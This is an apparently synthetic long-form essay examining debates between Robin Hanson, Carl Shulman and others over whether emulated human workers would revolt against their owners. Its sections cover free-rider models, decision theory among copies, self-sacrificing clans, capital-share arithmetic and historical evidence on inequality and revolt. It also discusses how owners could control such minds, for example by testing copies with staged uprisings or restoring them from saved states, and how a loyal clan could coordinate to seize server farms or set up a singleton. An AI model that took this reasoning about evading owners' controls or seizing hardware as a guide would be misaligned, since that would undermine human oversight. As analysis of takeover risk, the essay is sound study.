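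Alice's decision may depend more on whether she believes the promise than on how much she likes it. For every day she experiences in retirement, her former colleagues experience nearly three years. If they or their employers decide to take back her hardware, they can debate, plan and do it in less than a morning of her time. In Overcoming Bias' *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts because they have less awareness, wealth and influence than working emulations, are not very useful as allies, and would experience less time before civilisation becomes unstable and they die. By accepting, Alice would give up most of her power to punish a broken promise.

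She would therefore want somebody fast to protect her. Working members of her clan might do it, and so might workers in general if they expected to retire on the same terms. Hanson thinks retirees are protected by more than other people's kindness. After speaking to about 70 retired people, he wrote in his Overcoming Bias post *Retiring Humans* that many of them thought only empathy stopped younger people from killing them and taking their property, and that they found it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property rights. Those reasons would be weaker for workers who expected to be evicted without any retirement.

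A retired Alice in this example would also run at ordinary human speed, so she would depend on the same property rights as a biological shareholder. If owners gave every evicted worker such a retirement, many more people would have a stake in the system, though they would have little power.

An Alice who wanted to go on working, or to keep up with friends who still worked, might reasonably refuse the offer. So might an Alice who expected the era to end within two years and did not trust whatever came next. The offer appeals most to someone who sees no good alternative and trusts the people making it.

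### How the disagreement narrowed

In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky printed under Hanson's reply, Shulman agreed that the six measures and others like them could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's. He had already discussed disabling hardware and testing for loyalty, and he said he was arguing that Hanson's scenario implied powerful methods of control. This was a concession, because it meant that expropriation was no longer the likely outcome if the owners took precautions. By listing the measures, Hanson had also conceded to Shulman that low wages and a legal system would not keep the peace by themselves, and that somebody would have to plan for evictions.

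They still disagreed about what else the controls could do. Hanson said that repossessing bodies was like repossessing cars, and that checking for a peaceful history was like checking a job applicant's record. He thought neither was remotely sufficient to create a totalitarian world regime, and he compared Shulman's worry to the fear that less privacy on the internet would make the United States totalitarian. He was right that Shulman had not shown how eviction leads to world government. But his comparisons favored his own side, because no employer today can put a thousand copies of an applicant through a staged uprising and hire the one that doesn't revolt.

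Shulman asked Hanson for the probability that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use such methods to set up a singleton with values of its choosing. Hanson gave no number and instead asked for the model that led Shulman to expect a world regime. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it. Neither man established how likely such a takeover was. The six-month lead in Shulman's scenario is the condition that matters most, because at 1,000 times human speed it would give the leading project's workers 500 years of experience before a rival had any.

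Shulman also questioned whether people alive today would choose Hanson's scenario. Hanson had argued elsewhere that selfish people who bargain would give little weight to those with no power, and Shulman thought such people would agree to avoid a scenario like this. Hanson answered that if possible future people could join the bargain, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. He added that if nobody's choices harmed outsiders, a free labour market should be "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other arrangement could make everyone better off. Shulman pointed out that people who do not exist yet cannot take part in a bargain today.

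The proviso about outsiders is a weak point when applied to revolt. In the earlier example, an owner who evicts a million Alices without a retirement saves 860,000, but every other owner shares the risk of the uprising that may follow. Each owner therefore has a reason to spend too little on preventing revolt, and owners as a group might do better if the law required them all to pay for retirement.

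Hanson concluded that anyone today who can save some capital would benefit enormously from letting emulations multiply without restraint, but this is true only if the emulations let them keep that capital.

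## 2010: whether copies could act together

The million evicted Alices in Shulman's example share a grievance, but a revolt needs many of them to take a risk at the same time. Economists have a standard reason to doubt that people will do this, but copies of one person might be an exception. Shulman explored this possibility in a 2010 paper about emulations that would die for their clan, and Hanson replied in 2011.

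### One rebel in a million

The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a revolt succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each person would rather leave the risk to the others. This is the free-rider problem. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), the economist Gordon Tullock applied it to uprisings. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simple version of his model. A revolt may be sure to win, sure to lose, or so evenly balanced that one more rebel decides it. Joining changes the result only in the balanced case, so a selfish person should join only if

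chance of being decisive × value of victory > expected cost of joining.

Suppose victory is worth 1,000 to each Alice, enough to pay for 50 days of hardware, and the expected loss from joining is 100 because Google punishes the rebels it catches. Suppose also that Alice thinks every number of others joining, from none to all, is equally likely. Her chance of deciding the outcome is then about one in a million, so by joining she gains 0.001 on average and loses 100. Every other Alice can make the same calculation, so nobody joins, although each would be 900 better off if they all joined and won.

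An Alice who expects eviction tomorrow has less to lose than most rebels, but on these figures she should still stay out unless she would lose less than 0.001 by joining. Spoiling her last evening with friends would be a bigger loss than that. When the loss is so small, though, small satisfactions can also decide whether she joins. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, thinks Tullock overlooked mass revolts that begin when a few people protest because they have little to lose and like being part of a historic moment. Each new protester makes punishment less likely, which draws in others, and a government may fall even though nobody planned it.

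Such a cascade depends on differences between people. Suppose that of 100 workers, one will protest alone, another will join once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. Once the first person protests, all the others eventually join. If the 100 are instead copies who will each join only after 30 others have, nobody starts. But a false rumour that 30 have joined could make them all protest at once, so a clan might show no sign of unrest before it revolted.

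According to Apolte, Tullock expected the real danger to come from high officials, who are few enough for each to make a difference and can hope for posts in the next government. On a server farm, their counterparts would be the emulations who run security. Ten guards copied from one disgruntled person might be a greater threat to Google than a million programmers.

Olson's own solution was to reward only those who take part. Courtois and colleagues describe how Samuel Popkin applied this idea to Vietnam under French rule. Religious and communist organisations won peasants' support by representing them in court and getting their rents reduced, but they helped only those who joined. Popkin notes that a famine at the turn of the century killed 30,000 people in one region but caused no widespread protest. Peasants there did revolt in 1930–31, after a less severe famine, when more than 300 Communists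 were present to organise them.

Someone still has to take the risk of founding the organisation. *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* argues that eighteenth-century merchant sailors devised the round robin to get around this problem. They signed in a circle, so a captain could not tell who had signed first. Emulations might find it easier to start, because a clan that borrows money and deals with employers as a unit is already organised.

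### Caring about the other copies

The calculation changes if rebels care about each other. Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, argues that a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive can be worth taking for someone who wants millions of people to benefit. If Alice values another Alice's gain at a fifth of her own, victory is worth about 200 million to her, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 200, twice what she gives up by joining. She would break even if she valued the others' gains at a tenth of her own.

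Shadmehr shows in *Protest Puzzles* that this can hold for a group of any size. In his model, as the group grows, each person's chance of being decisive falls in proportion to its size, but the total benefit to others rises in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. Few humans care even a tenth as much about a million strangers as about themselves, but Alice would only have to care that much about a million copies of herself, who remember her childhood.

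News that others will join a revolt can either encourage or discourage people from joining. Shadmehr discusses an experiment in Hong Kong in which potential protesters became less likely to turn out after learning that others were more likely to. He explains that when a small share of the population is enough for success, extra protesters make each one less necessary, but when success requires a large share, they make it more achievable. A report of strong support might therefore discourage some Alices from joining if 10% of them could seize the server farm, but it would encourage them if it took 90%.

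Shadmehr's result also requires people to differ somewhat from each other. Someone who would lose little by protesting, and knows that everyone else is very like her, will expect plenty of others to protest without her. Exact copies are the extreme case. Either they all join or none does, and one more rebel makes no difference either way. If Alice counts only what her own action causes, being identical to the others makes her free-rider problem worse.

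### If I join, do we all join?

Alice might instead reason that if a million copies of her have the same memories and face the same choice, they will probably all decide as she does. Identical twins could reason this way about each other, but with less confidence, because they have lived different lives.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to act. Causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results. Alice's decision has no effect on the other machines, so she saves 100 by staying out whether or not the other Alices join, and she should stay out. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If Alice joins, she learns that the others have almost certainly joined too. If a revolt by the whole clan has an even chance of success, joining brings an expected gain of 500 minus the cost of 100, or 400. Staying out means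 that everyone stays out and she gets nothing, so she should join.

A causal theorist would say Alice is mistaking a sign for a cause, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. An evidential theorist would answer that clans who reason causally get nothing, while clans who reason evidentially average 400 each.

Even on the evidential view, the argument weakens as the copies' lives diverge. Suppose the chance of success rises in proportion to turnout, from zero if nobody joins to 50% if everyone does. Alice should then join only if her joining makes it at least 20 percentage points more likely that any given other copy has joined. Two copies made a minute ago would easily pass this test, but two that have spent years with different managers and friends might not.

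Real twins give a rough idea of how weak the link could become. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues gave each participant 20 points to keep or put into a fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among four people. Each player therefore did best by keeping everything while the others gave. Among 98 pairs of identical twins, the correlation between twins' contributions was only 0.05 when they did not know what the rest of their group would give, and 0.21 when they knew the others had been generous. For a yes-or-no choice, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that one twin was about 21 percentage points more likely to say yes if the other said yes than if the other said no, which is barely enough for Alice to join.

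Results from twins probably understate how alike copies would be, since twins do not share memories, and people may not show their deepest loyalties over small sums of money. The game was also a noisy measure. About three years later, 73 of the players tried a modified version, and the choices they made without knowing what others would give had a correlation of only 0.24 with their earlier ones. Still, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through three years in about 26 hours, so the members of a clan could start to diverge within a day of human time.

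Self-knowledge also weakens the argument. If Alice already knows how angry and frightened she is, she can guess what the others will do, and she learns little more about them from her final decision.

Copies could try to stay similar. Hanson suggests in his blog post *Help Me Imagine* that they might match their work, living arrangements and even choice of films, so that what happens to one remains relevant to the rest. They could also talk to each other. *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted on Econlib, describes members of large clans as having perhaps billions of "super-twins" they can talk to or ask for help at any time. Tännsjö reports that people in experiments cooperate much more when they can talk, partly because they make promises to each other. Being able to trust a promise may matter more to a clan planning a revolt than agreeing about decision theory.

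### Clans that sacrifice their members

Shulman argues in his 2010 paper that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. His argument does not rely on twin reasoning.

Such willingness would be profitable. A clan could save Alice at her most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for every short job and delete it afterwards, so that no copy worked while tired. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour. The clan could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best and delete the others. Emulations that wanted to go on living would try to escape. The more productive clans could outbid them for hardware, as the Bobs outbid the Alices, and Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the population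 in an unregulated market. Countries that banned the practice might fall behind economically and then militarily.

Some people may already have suitable attitudes. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If she cared equally about two copies, she would want them to care equally about each other, and she could try to train herself to feel that way before she is copied.

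In 2008 Shulman had described a state that restarts its copies from saved versions before their values drift. Members of a superorganism would agree to these restarts.

Shulman warns that such a state could become a permanent tyranny, with perhaps one loyal copy watching each of the other residents. Superorganisms might also be more willing to start wars. He imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Individuals who valued their own lives would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine and replace the dead with new copies. If its hardware doubled every 30 days, it could restore its numbers in about 100 days.

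The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Shulman suggests that a reliable police force could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two distrustful governments could appoint joint inspection teams with copies from each side. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, to prevent hidden codes, and regularly return to saved states so that they could not take secrets home. Such agreements might limit the competition that would otherwise push clans into risky changes to their own minds. Shulman concludes that people should choose and train the first emulations carefully, since their descendants might run such a system.

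### Loyal rebels and loyal debtors

A superorganism would have no free-rider problem among its members, and the threat of heavy losses would not deter it. But it would also have less reason to rebel, because an emulation that accepts deletion after every job will not fight a landlord over her own eviction. The clan would revolt only if the landlord threatened something it valued as a whole, such as its property, its aims or its last surviving members. Google might therefore avoid a revolt by promising to store one saved copy of Alice and run her again when there was work.

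Loyalty also helps a clan control its own members. Suppose a million Alices have such a good record of repaying debts that lenders charge each of them 0.50 a day less than other borrowers, saving the clan 500,000 a day. If investments double every 30 days, as in the retirement example, those savings are worth about 21 million. Now suppose 1,000 of the Alices plan to seize a server farm worth 5 million, and lenders will blame the whole clan. The other Alices have a strong reason to stop them, and know better than any outside police force how an Alice would hide. This makes clan-wide credit penalties, which Hanson proposed in 1994, more effective.

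But suppose the clan could take 100 million by acting together. With a 50% chance of success, its expected gain would be 50 million, more than its reputation is worth. A loyal clan would therefore prevent small revolts that harmed it, but might join a large one if the expected gain exceeded the value of its reputation.

### Hanson's doubts

Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate well even before the paper appeared. In the 2008 exchange that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he remarked that twins fight and ideologues quarrel, then predicted that early emulations would not cooperate well enough to "support strong cartels". But a revolt might need only a day of unity, unlike a cartel, whose members must resist the temptation to cheat for years.

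Hanson's reply to the paper, *Shulman On Superorgs*, appeared in October 2011. He agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, but thinks relying on shared values to achieve it has large drawbacks. Companies and species tend to share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them back into one mind. A clan that kept returning everyone to the same saved copy of Alice would lose much of that learning, and the Alice who was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted humans to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably make them worse in some other way, such as less mentally agile.

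Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman describes. As in his 1994 paper, an emulation would accept a copy's terms before making it, including eviction for non-payment. He thinks that getting people to keep to such terms peacefully would take much less selection than creating devotion to a superorganism. He expects emulations' organisations to be at most somewhat larger than ours, with no particular tendency to take over civilisation.

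This is a strong reply to the prediction that a few superorganisms would rule the world, but a weaker one to the fear of revolt, because rebels can share an enemy and a plan without sharing all their values. Hanson also says that the workers who do a particular range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and would coordinate a bit better as a result. The Alices are workers of this kind. A contract that ends Alice's life when she cannot pay is useful to Google only if somebody can enforce it against a million Alices who break it together.

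### When copying helps rebels

Copying helps rebels most if one clan is strong enough to win alone, its members have not been apart for long, and they all face the same loss at the same time. If the clan needs others, the free-rider problem returns, this time between clans. Suppose each clan acts as one body and cares only about itself, and each member values victory at 1,000 and avoiding the risk at 100, as before. A clan should then join only if the chance that its joining decides the outcome is more than 10%. If five equally powerful clans share a server farm, and each thinks every number of allies equally likely, that chance is 20%. With the 1,000 clans that Hanson expects to earn most of the wages, it is 0.1%. An owner would therefore be safer with many clans on each server farm than with one or two.

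Intense loyalty within clans could make alliances between clans even harder. Tännsjö cites research suggesting that close-knit subgroups threaten cooperation in the larger group. A million unrelated workers might identify with all emulations, while a million copies of Alice might identify mainly with each other and betray the copies of Bob for a better deal.

Similarity also makes copies easier to predict. If one Alice's choice is good evidence of what the others will do, Google can put a single copy in a simulation, give her a convincing chance to rebel, and learn how the rest would probably respond. As the Alices' lives diverge, the test becomes less informative, but each Alice also becomes less sure that the others will join her.

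## 2011: how much a revolt could win

The examples above used a made-up figure of 1,000 for what victory was worth to each Alice. Free workers already own themselves and have no debts to cancel, so their gain from a revolt would depend on the capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to the owners of land, machines and other assets. Hanson thinks this share would be modest, but two bloggers who argued about his scenario in May 2011 wrote as if it would be enormous.

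### Plenty for people, subsistence for robots

After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan published a summary of what they agreed on, which is reprinted in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought they keep wages at subsistence. Humans would get richer because they own the capital, while robots would earn subsistence wages. Caplan added that robots will feel no envy if they have no mental states. Readers of Econlib (2011) pointed out that this offers no reassurance in Hanson's scenario, which assumes that emulations have human-like minds.

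The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in ThinkProgress with *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*. He rewrote the slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which he recognised as Karl Marx's forecast. The forecast had been wrong for about 150 years, but he thought it could still come true, and that socialism would then be the right answer. He thought people could share the surplus peacefully if the robots were mere machines, but he expected "an eventual slave revolt and Communist revolution" if they were sentient.

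Of the two, only a communist revolution would be any use to emulations that were already free.

Caplan answered on Econlib that he was baffled. He agreed that the robots would be mere machines, but people would own them, and rich people rarely give up their property quietly. They would invest less, spend more and move their capital abroad. Later they would have their robots look for ways to beat the system instead of raising productivity. A more violent transition might end in a "high tech Russian Civil War", in which robots did the killing and humans still died. He also thought taking the owners' property would be pointless, because the economy would be so productive that even a token amount of property would make a human rich, and a little charity would look after anyone who had none. A reader objected that rents would rise exorbitantly and that humans need a lot of land for food and lodging,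 so a token holding might not pay for somewhere to live.

Because Caplan treated the robots as mere machines, he answered only half of Yglesias's reply. He explained why owners would fight and what might be lost in the fighting, but not whether sentient workers could gain enough to make a revolt worthwhile.

### A modest fraction of total wealth

Hanson claimed in "The Poor Don't Revolt", a post on Overcoming Bias, that robots who took everything the owners had would gain "only a modest fraction of total wealth".

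A reader challenged him with the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard equation for how capital and labour combine. In a common version,

output = capital^0.3 × labour^0.7.

If employers pay each worker what the last worker adds, wages are always 70% of output and the owners of capital get the other 30%, regardless of the amount of labor or capital. Doubling the number of workers without adding capital raises output by 62% and cuts each worker's wage by 19%, but total wages are still 70% of the larger output. The reader concluded that capital would still earn 30% in a world of emulations, and that taking this share would make each worker almost 50% better off if the takeover cost nothing. Apparently it was Hanson who replied, without signing, that 30% is a modest fraction and that he expected it to shrink once there were emulations.

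The exact gain is 43%. Suppose an economy produces 100,000 a day. Its 3,500 free workers earn 20 each, or 70,000 in total, and the owners receive the other 30,000. If the workers seize everything and share it equally, each gets 28.57 a day, which is 8.57 more than before. If fighting destroys 20% of output, they share 80,000 and each gets 22.86, a gain of 14%. If it destroys 30%, each gets 20, the same as before the revolt.

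The gain is smaller still if emulations already own some of the capital. If humans own half of it and copy clans own the other half, emulations receive 85,000 a day before any revolt. A successful revolt that expropriated the humans but cut output by 20% would leave emulations with 80,000 a day, so they would be poorer.

However, these averages apply only if every worker shares in the winnings. If a tenth of the workers could seize the owners' income on their own and keep it, they would gain about 86 a day each, more than four times their wage. Hanson's claim is therefore a better argument against a mass uprising than against a takeover by one well-placed clan.

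### How likely would victory have to be?

Rebels also have to consider defeat. Suppose workers now receive a fraction *k* of output, fighting destroys a fraction *d*, and defeated rebels lose everything. If they revolt and win, they have 1 − *d* of the old output. If they stay at work, they have *k* for certain. A revolt pays on average only if

chance of victory > *k* / (1 − *d*).

If *k* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, the workers need more than an 87.5% chance of winning. Few rebels could be that confident. The calculation supports Hanson well, but it depends on several assumptions.

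It treats the workers as one person who decides for them all, so it leaves out the free-rider problem. It also assumes that the alternative to revolt is steady work at the present wage. An Alice who expects eviction tomorrow has almost nothing to lose, so her *k* is close to zero. Debtors could cancel their repayments as well as seize capital, and slaves could win their freedom, so neither has the same *k* as a free worker.

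The chance of victory that rebels need depends heavily on the penalty for defeat. Owners who beat a revolt would still want the work done, and might take back most of the rebels at lower pay. If defeated rebels lose only a tenth of their income, they have 63,000 a day, compared with 80,000 if they win and 70,000 if they never try. They need only a 41% chance of victory to break even on average. An owner who can replace every rebel with a copy of someone else has less reason to be lenient.

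The formula also treats the destruction as permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, assume that a revolution reduces income only while it lasts, and that the poor then benefit forever from what they seized. If fighting stops work for a week but leaves the server farms intact, the chance of success the workers need to justify a revolt falls from 87.5% towards 70%.

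### A condition for revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson built their model to explain why some countries became stable democracies and others did not. A rich elite governs, and the poor can threaten it with a revolution, which always succeeds if a large enough fraction of them join. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, sets out the simplest version of the condition under which the poor would gain. If the rich receive a fraction θ of income and a revolution destroys a fraction μ, the poor have 1 − θ before it and 1 − μ afterwards. They are better off if

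θ > μ.

With a capital share of 30% and losses of 20%, workers meet this condition. The condition is the same as the test above when victory is certain, since θ is 1 − *k* and μ is *d*. Workers with an 80% chance of winning would still meet Acemoglu and Robinson's condition but would, on average, lose by revolting.

Apolte objects that the condition shows only that a group could gain, not why any member would take part. He thinks it repeats Marx's mistake of treating a class as though it decided like a person. He adds that some revolutionaries, including Lenin and Castro, were never poor, so a revolution need not depend on the income of the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that participants get private benefits. A copy clan might come closer than any human class to deciding like one person, if its members' lives have not diverged too far.

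Owners who see a revolt coming can try to buy it off. If the workers in the example were certain to win, they would end up with 80,000 a day, so the owners could remove the gain from revolting by handing over 10,000 of their 30,000. But the owners can stop paying once the rebels have gone back to work. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites have sometimes extended the vote, which commits them to future redistribution in a way that a promise does not. The poor also have less income to lose from a revolution during a recession. A new programming language could likewise leave a single clan of emulations with less to lose while the rest of the economy boomed.

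### What a 43% gain buys at subsistence

A comfortable human would welcome a 43% rise but would hardly think it worth dying for. An Alice on subsistence spends her entire daily wage of 20 on running costs, so the extra 8.57 would be her first spare money. Even the 2.86 left after a destructive war would let her save for the first time.

The test doesn't account for this because it counts every unit of income as equally valuable. Suppose Alice values her present life at 10 and her life after a costly victory at 20. She then needs only a 50% chance of winning for a revolt to be worthwhile, not 87.5%. But if she values her present life at 100 and the better one at 105, she needs more than 95%. Hanson predicted in 1994 that investors would mostly copy people who value life even when it is hard, and those people's values would be closer to the second example. How much a poor worker wants to go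 on living may therefore matter more than the size of the capital share.

Caplan warned that expropriation would slow growth, but growth does little for a worker on subsistence, because however fast the economy expands, people add copies until the wage falls back to 20. Growth matters more to an Alice who cares how many copies of her there are. Suppose a revolt immediately raised the workers' total income by 43%, but the economy then doubled every 60 days instead of every 30. After about a month, the workers' total income would be lower than their wages would have been without the revolt, and they could support fewer copies.

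Copying could also use up the gains from a revolt. If every new copy received an equal share of the seized capital's income, the population would grow until each member was back at 20. In the Cobb-Douglas model with a fixed amount of capital, this happens when there are about 11,500 workers, a little over three times as many as before. If the number of workers doubled every 30 days, they would reach that number in 51 days. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 51 days as about 140 years of better living, though a biological human might well consider the revolt wasted.

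The victors could make their gains last by limiting copying, but Hanson thought such limits require intrusive surveillance. Or they could keep the shares for themselves and hire newcomers at 20 a day. The rebels would then be owners with a poor workforce, which might also consider a revolt.

### The costs that remain

A revolt cannot eliminate the cost of running hardware. Suppose that of the 20 Alice pays each day, 17 covers power, repairs and replacement chips, and 3 is the landlord's profit. If she and her friends seize the server farm, they save the 3 but still have to pay the other 17. The landlord's profit is already counted in the owners' 30,000, so it does not add to what a revolt could win.

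The owners' income also includes money they must spend to replace equipment as it wears out. If this takes a tenth of output, the owners have 20,000 a day to lose, not 30,000. A revolt that destroys nothing would then raise each worker's income by 29%. If fighting destroys a fifth of output and of the equipment, the workers have 80,000, spend 8,000 on replacements and share 72,000. That is less than 3% more than they had before, and they would need a 97% chance of victory to justify the risk.

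Replacing equipment may use up more of the owners' income in future, leaving less for rebels to take. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell expects equipment to lose value faster as technology advances, because machines become obsolete sooner and complex ones do not last as long as simple ones. A computer, for example, loses value faster than a footstool.

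Some of what is left would normally pay for growth. If the owners live on 5,000 a day and invest the other 15,000 in new machines, then after a revolt, workers who want the economy to keep growing at the same rate can spend only the 5,000. They would also gain the new machines, but the income they could spend would rise by only 7%.

### Are emulations labour or capital?

One of Hanson's readers asked whether emulations count as capital or labour. The answer changes the capital share but not what the workers produce or consume. If the 3,500 workers are free, the capital share is 30%. If somebody owns them, their earnings go to their owner, and the whole 100,000 counts as income from capital.

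In this test, *k* should measure what workers consume, whether or not they receive it as wages. Enslaved workers receive no wages, but their owner spends 20 a day on keeping each of them running, and they would lose that if they were defeated. Putting a capital share of 100% into the test would wrongly make *k* zero, so that any chance of victory, however small, would justify a revolt. A slave and a free worker at subsistence have the same 30,000 to gain in money, though their other reasons to revolt are very different.

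*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which labour's share of income falls to zero. Computers can do every kind of work, though some tasks take more computing than others. As computing grows without limit, a worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing needed to do the same work. If a unit of computing is worth $2 a day and replacing somebody takes 10 units, that person can earn no more than $20 a day. Human wages stay positive, and on average Restrepo expects them to be higher than before such AI existed. But because computing keeps growing while the number of humans is limited, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers.

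For an emulation that needs 10 units of computing to run, Restrepo's upper limit is the subsistence wage of 20. A free emulation receives the 20 and pays it to the computer's owner. If the emulation is a slave, or a program with no legal standing, the owner collects the 20 directly. Hanson can therefore say that most of the income goes to wages, and Restrepo can say that most of it goes to computers, even though they describe nearly the same payments.

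This makes it less reassuring to call the prize "modest". If workers counted only the income left after paying to stay alive, the owners would have all of it.

### Would the capital share rise or fall?

How much a revolt could win still depends heavily on the share that goes to owners when emulations are free and count as workers. The table applies the test to five possible shares.

| Capital share | Gain from seizing everything | Gain if fighting destroys 20% | Chance of victory needed in that case |
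|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | a loss of 16% | none is high enough |
| 30% | 43% | 14% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 400% | 300% | 25% |
| 95% | 1,900% | 1,500% | about 6% |

Trammell reports that capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. He attributes this stability to the way capital and labour depend on each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the people who can use them earn more. He compares the owners of capital to the owners of oases. One of them can get richer by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls. Robots that can do any job would change this, because they would remain useful however many there were. Trammell expects the share of income paid to robot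 owners to rise towards 100%.

Trammell and Hanson disagree partly about who owns the worker. Trammell's robots are capital, so their earnings go to their owners, while Hanson's emulations are free and their earnings count as wages.

The rest depends on how easily machines and workers can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, capital and labour mostly need each other, and above 1, they mostly compete. In the usual model, when the amount of capital per worker changes, the ratio of capital income to wages changes in proportion to

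(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If capital starts with a 30% share of income and the number of workers grows tenfold while capital stays the same, the new share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 2, the capital share falls to 12%, as Hanson expects. If σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, it stays at 30%. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 81%, because ten times as many workers compete to use each machine. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. If that remained true after emulations arrived, a large increase in the number of workers would enrich the owners of everything else.

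Hanson's case is stronger if capital grows as fast as the workforce. Factories that can build bodies for emulations can presumably build machines just as fast, so only land and other natural resources would stay scarce. Trammell puts the share of world income that goes to these resources at about 5%. Seizing them all would raise workers' income by about 5%, and a war that destroyed a fifth of output would leave the winners much worse off. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson 2016) describes emulations that live in a few dense cities and could easily buy the rest of the planet, but don't care enough to bother. Hanson still thinks wars and revolutions among emulations are probably the main long-run risk to humans.

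Land may not stay cheap. Trammell thinks natural resources' share could remain low for a long time but would presumably approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories had filled the world. An economy that doubled every month might reach that point quickly, so workers who were right to leave landowners alone one year could have a strong reason to dispossess them a year or two later.

Other economists doubt that capital would take everything. Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that accumulation alone would wipe out labour's share only if the return on capital stayed above depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, however much capital had built up. A scarce input such as land could stop the process by lowering the return. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes another possibility, in which people spend nearly all their income on things that only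 a human can provide, such as live music and sport. That would help biological humans keep a wage, but it would help emulations only if audiences accepted them as human performers, and even then competition from copies would push down what most of them earned.

A high capital share makes a revolt more tempting but not necessarily more likely to succeed. Trammell warns that a ruling elite may be able to suppress revolutions much more easily if it has a robotic army that obeys without needing popular support. At a capital share of 80%, workers might be willing to revolt for a 25% chance of victory but have only a 5% chance. He also argues that people can gain power from their ability to destroy things as well as to produce them, and gives the example of a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. Emulations who run the power stations and server farms would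 have this destructive power even if each one were easy to replace. They could demand a larger share without seizing anything, and an owner who stood to lose 20% of output in a fight might prefer to pay.

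## Whether poverty and inequality have caused revolts

Hanson argues that free workers could win little by revolting, and also that the poor have rarely risen against the rich, even in very unequal societies. In "Inequality Doesn't Cause Revolt", a short post on Overcoming Bias, he tried to support the historical claim with figures on three famous revolutions.

### France, Russia and America

French income inequality was high in the eighteenth century, fell between 1790 and 1815, and rose from about 1830 until sometime in the 1860s. Russian inequality in 1904, the year before the country's first revolution, was middling for its time and lower than today's inequality in China, the United States or Russia. The American colonies in 1774 had higher average incomes than Britain, even counting slave households, and colonists' incomes were much more equal than those in England and Wales. Hanson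 guesses that people blame revolutions on inequality because doing so feels like a nice way to show support for equality.

Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias disputed most of this. French inequality was high when the revolution began in 1789, and one reader suggested that it fell afterwards because the revolutionaries confiscated the nobles' estates. During the decades when inequality rose, France had an uprising in Paris in 1832, a revolution in 1848 and a coup soon after. The American rebels, backed by their local governments, threw off a distant ruler and did not overthrow the rich at home. One reader counted one case as weakly against Hanson, one as weakly for him and one as irrelevant.

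Hanson then added a note conceding that the French data were not "so relevant" to his point. A reader objected that the data were evidence against it. Hanson appears to have replied, accepting that the high inequality before the revolution counted against him but maintaining that the later change was irrelevant.

Another reader thought Hanson should have started with the most unequal societies and counted how many had revolts, rather than starting with revolts. Suppose there are 100 equal countries and 100 unequal ones, and inequality doubles the chance of a revolution in a given decade from 3% to 6%. On average there will be nine revolutions that decade, three of them in equal countries. A random pick of three of the nine has about a 76% chance of including at least one equal country. Hanson's cases show that revolutions can happen without extreme inequality, but not that inequality has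 no effect.

The Russian case also depends on whether one measures income or land. Income inequality may have been moderate, but the University of Tübingen's *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war* (2025) reports that land ownership was extremely unequal before the revolution of October 1917. Hanson's scenario could have a similar gap between income and property. Most emulations would earn about the same low wage, so society would look fairly equal if one measured only their wages, even if a few people owned nearly all the capital.

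### What larger samples show

Studies of many countries have long disagreed about whether poverty and inequality cause revolts. *Misperceiving Inequality* (Gimpelson and Treisman, 2015) quotes a 2013 review which says that scholars had tested for almost half a century whether inequality leads to political violence and had found "little empirical support".

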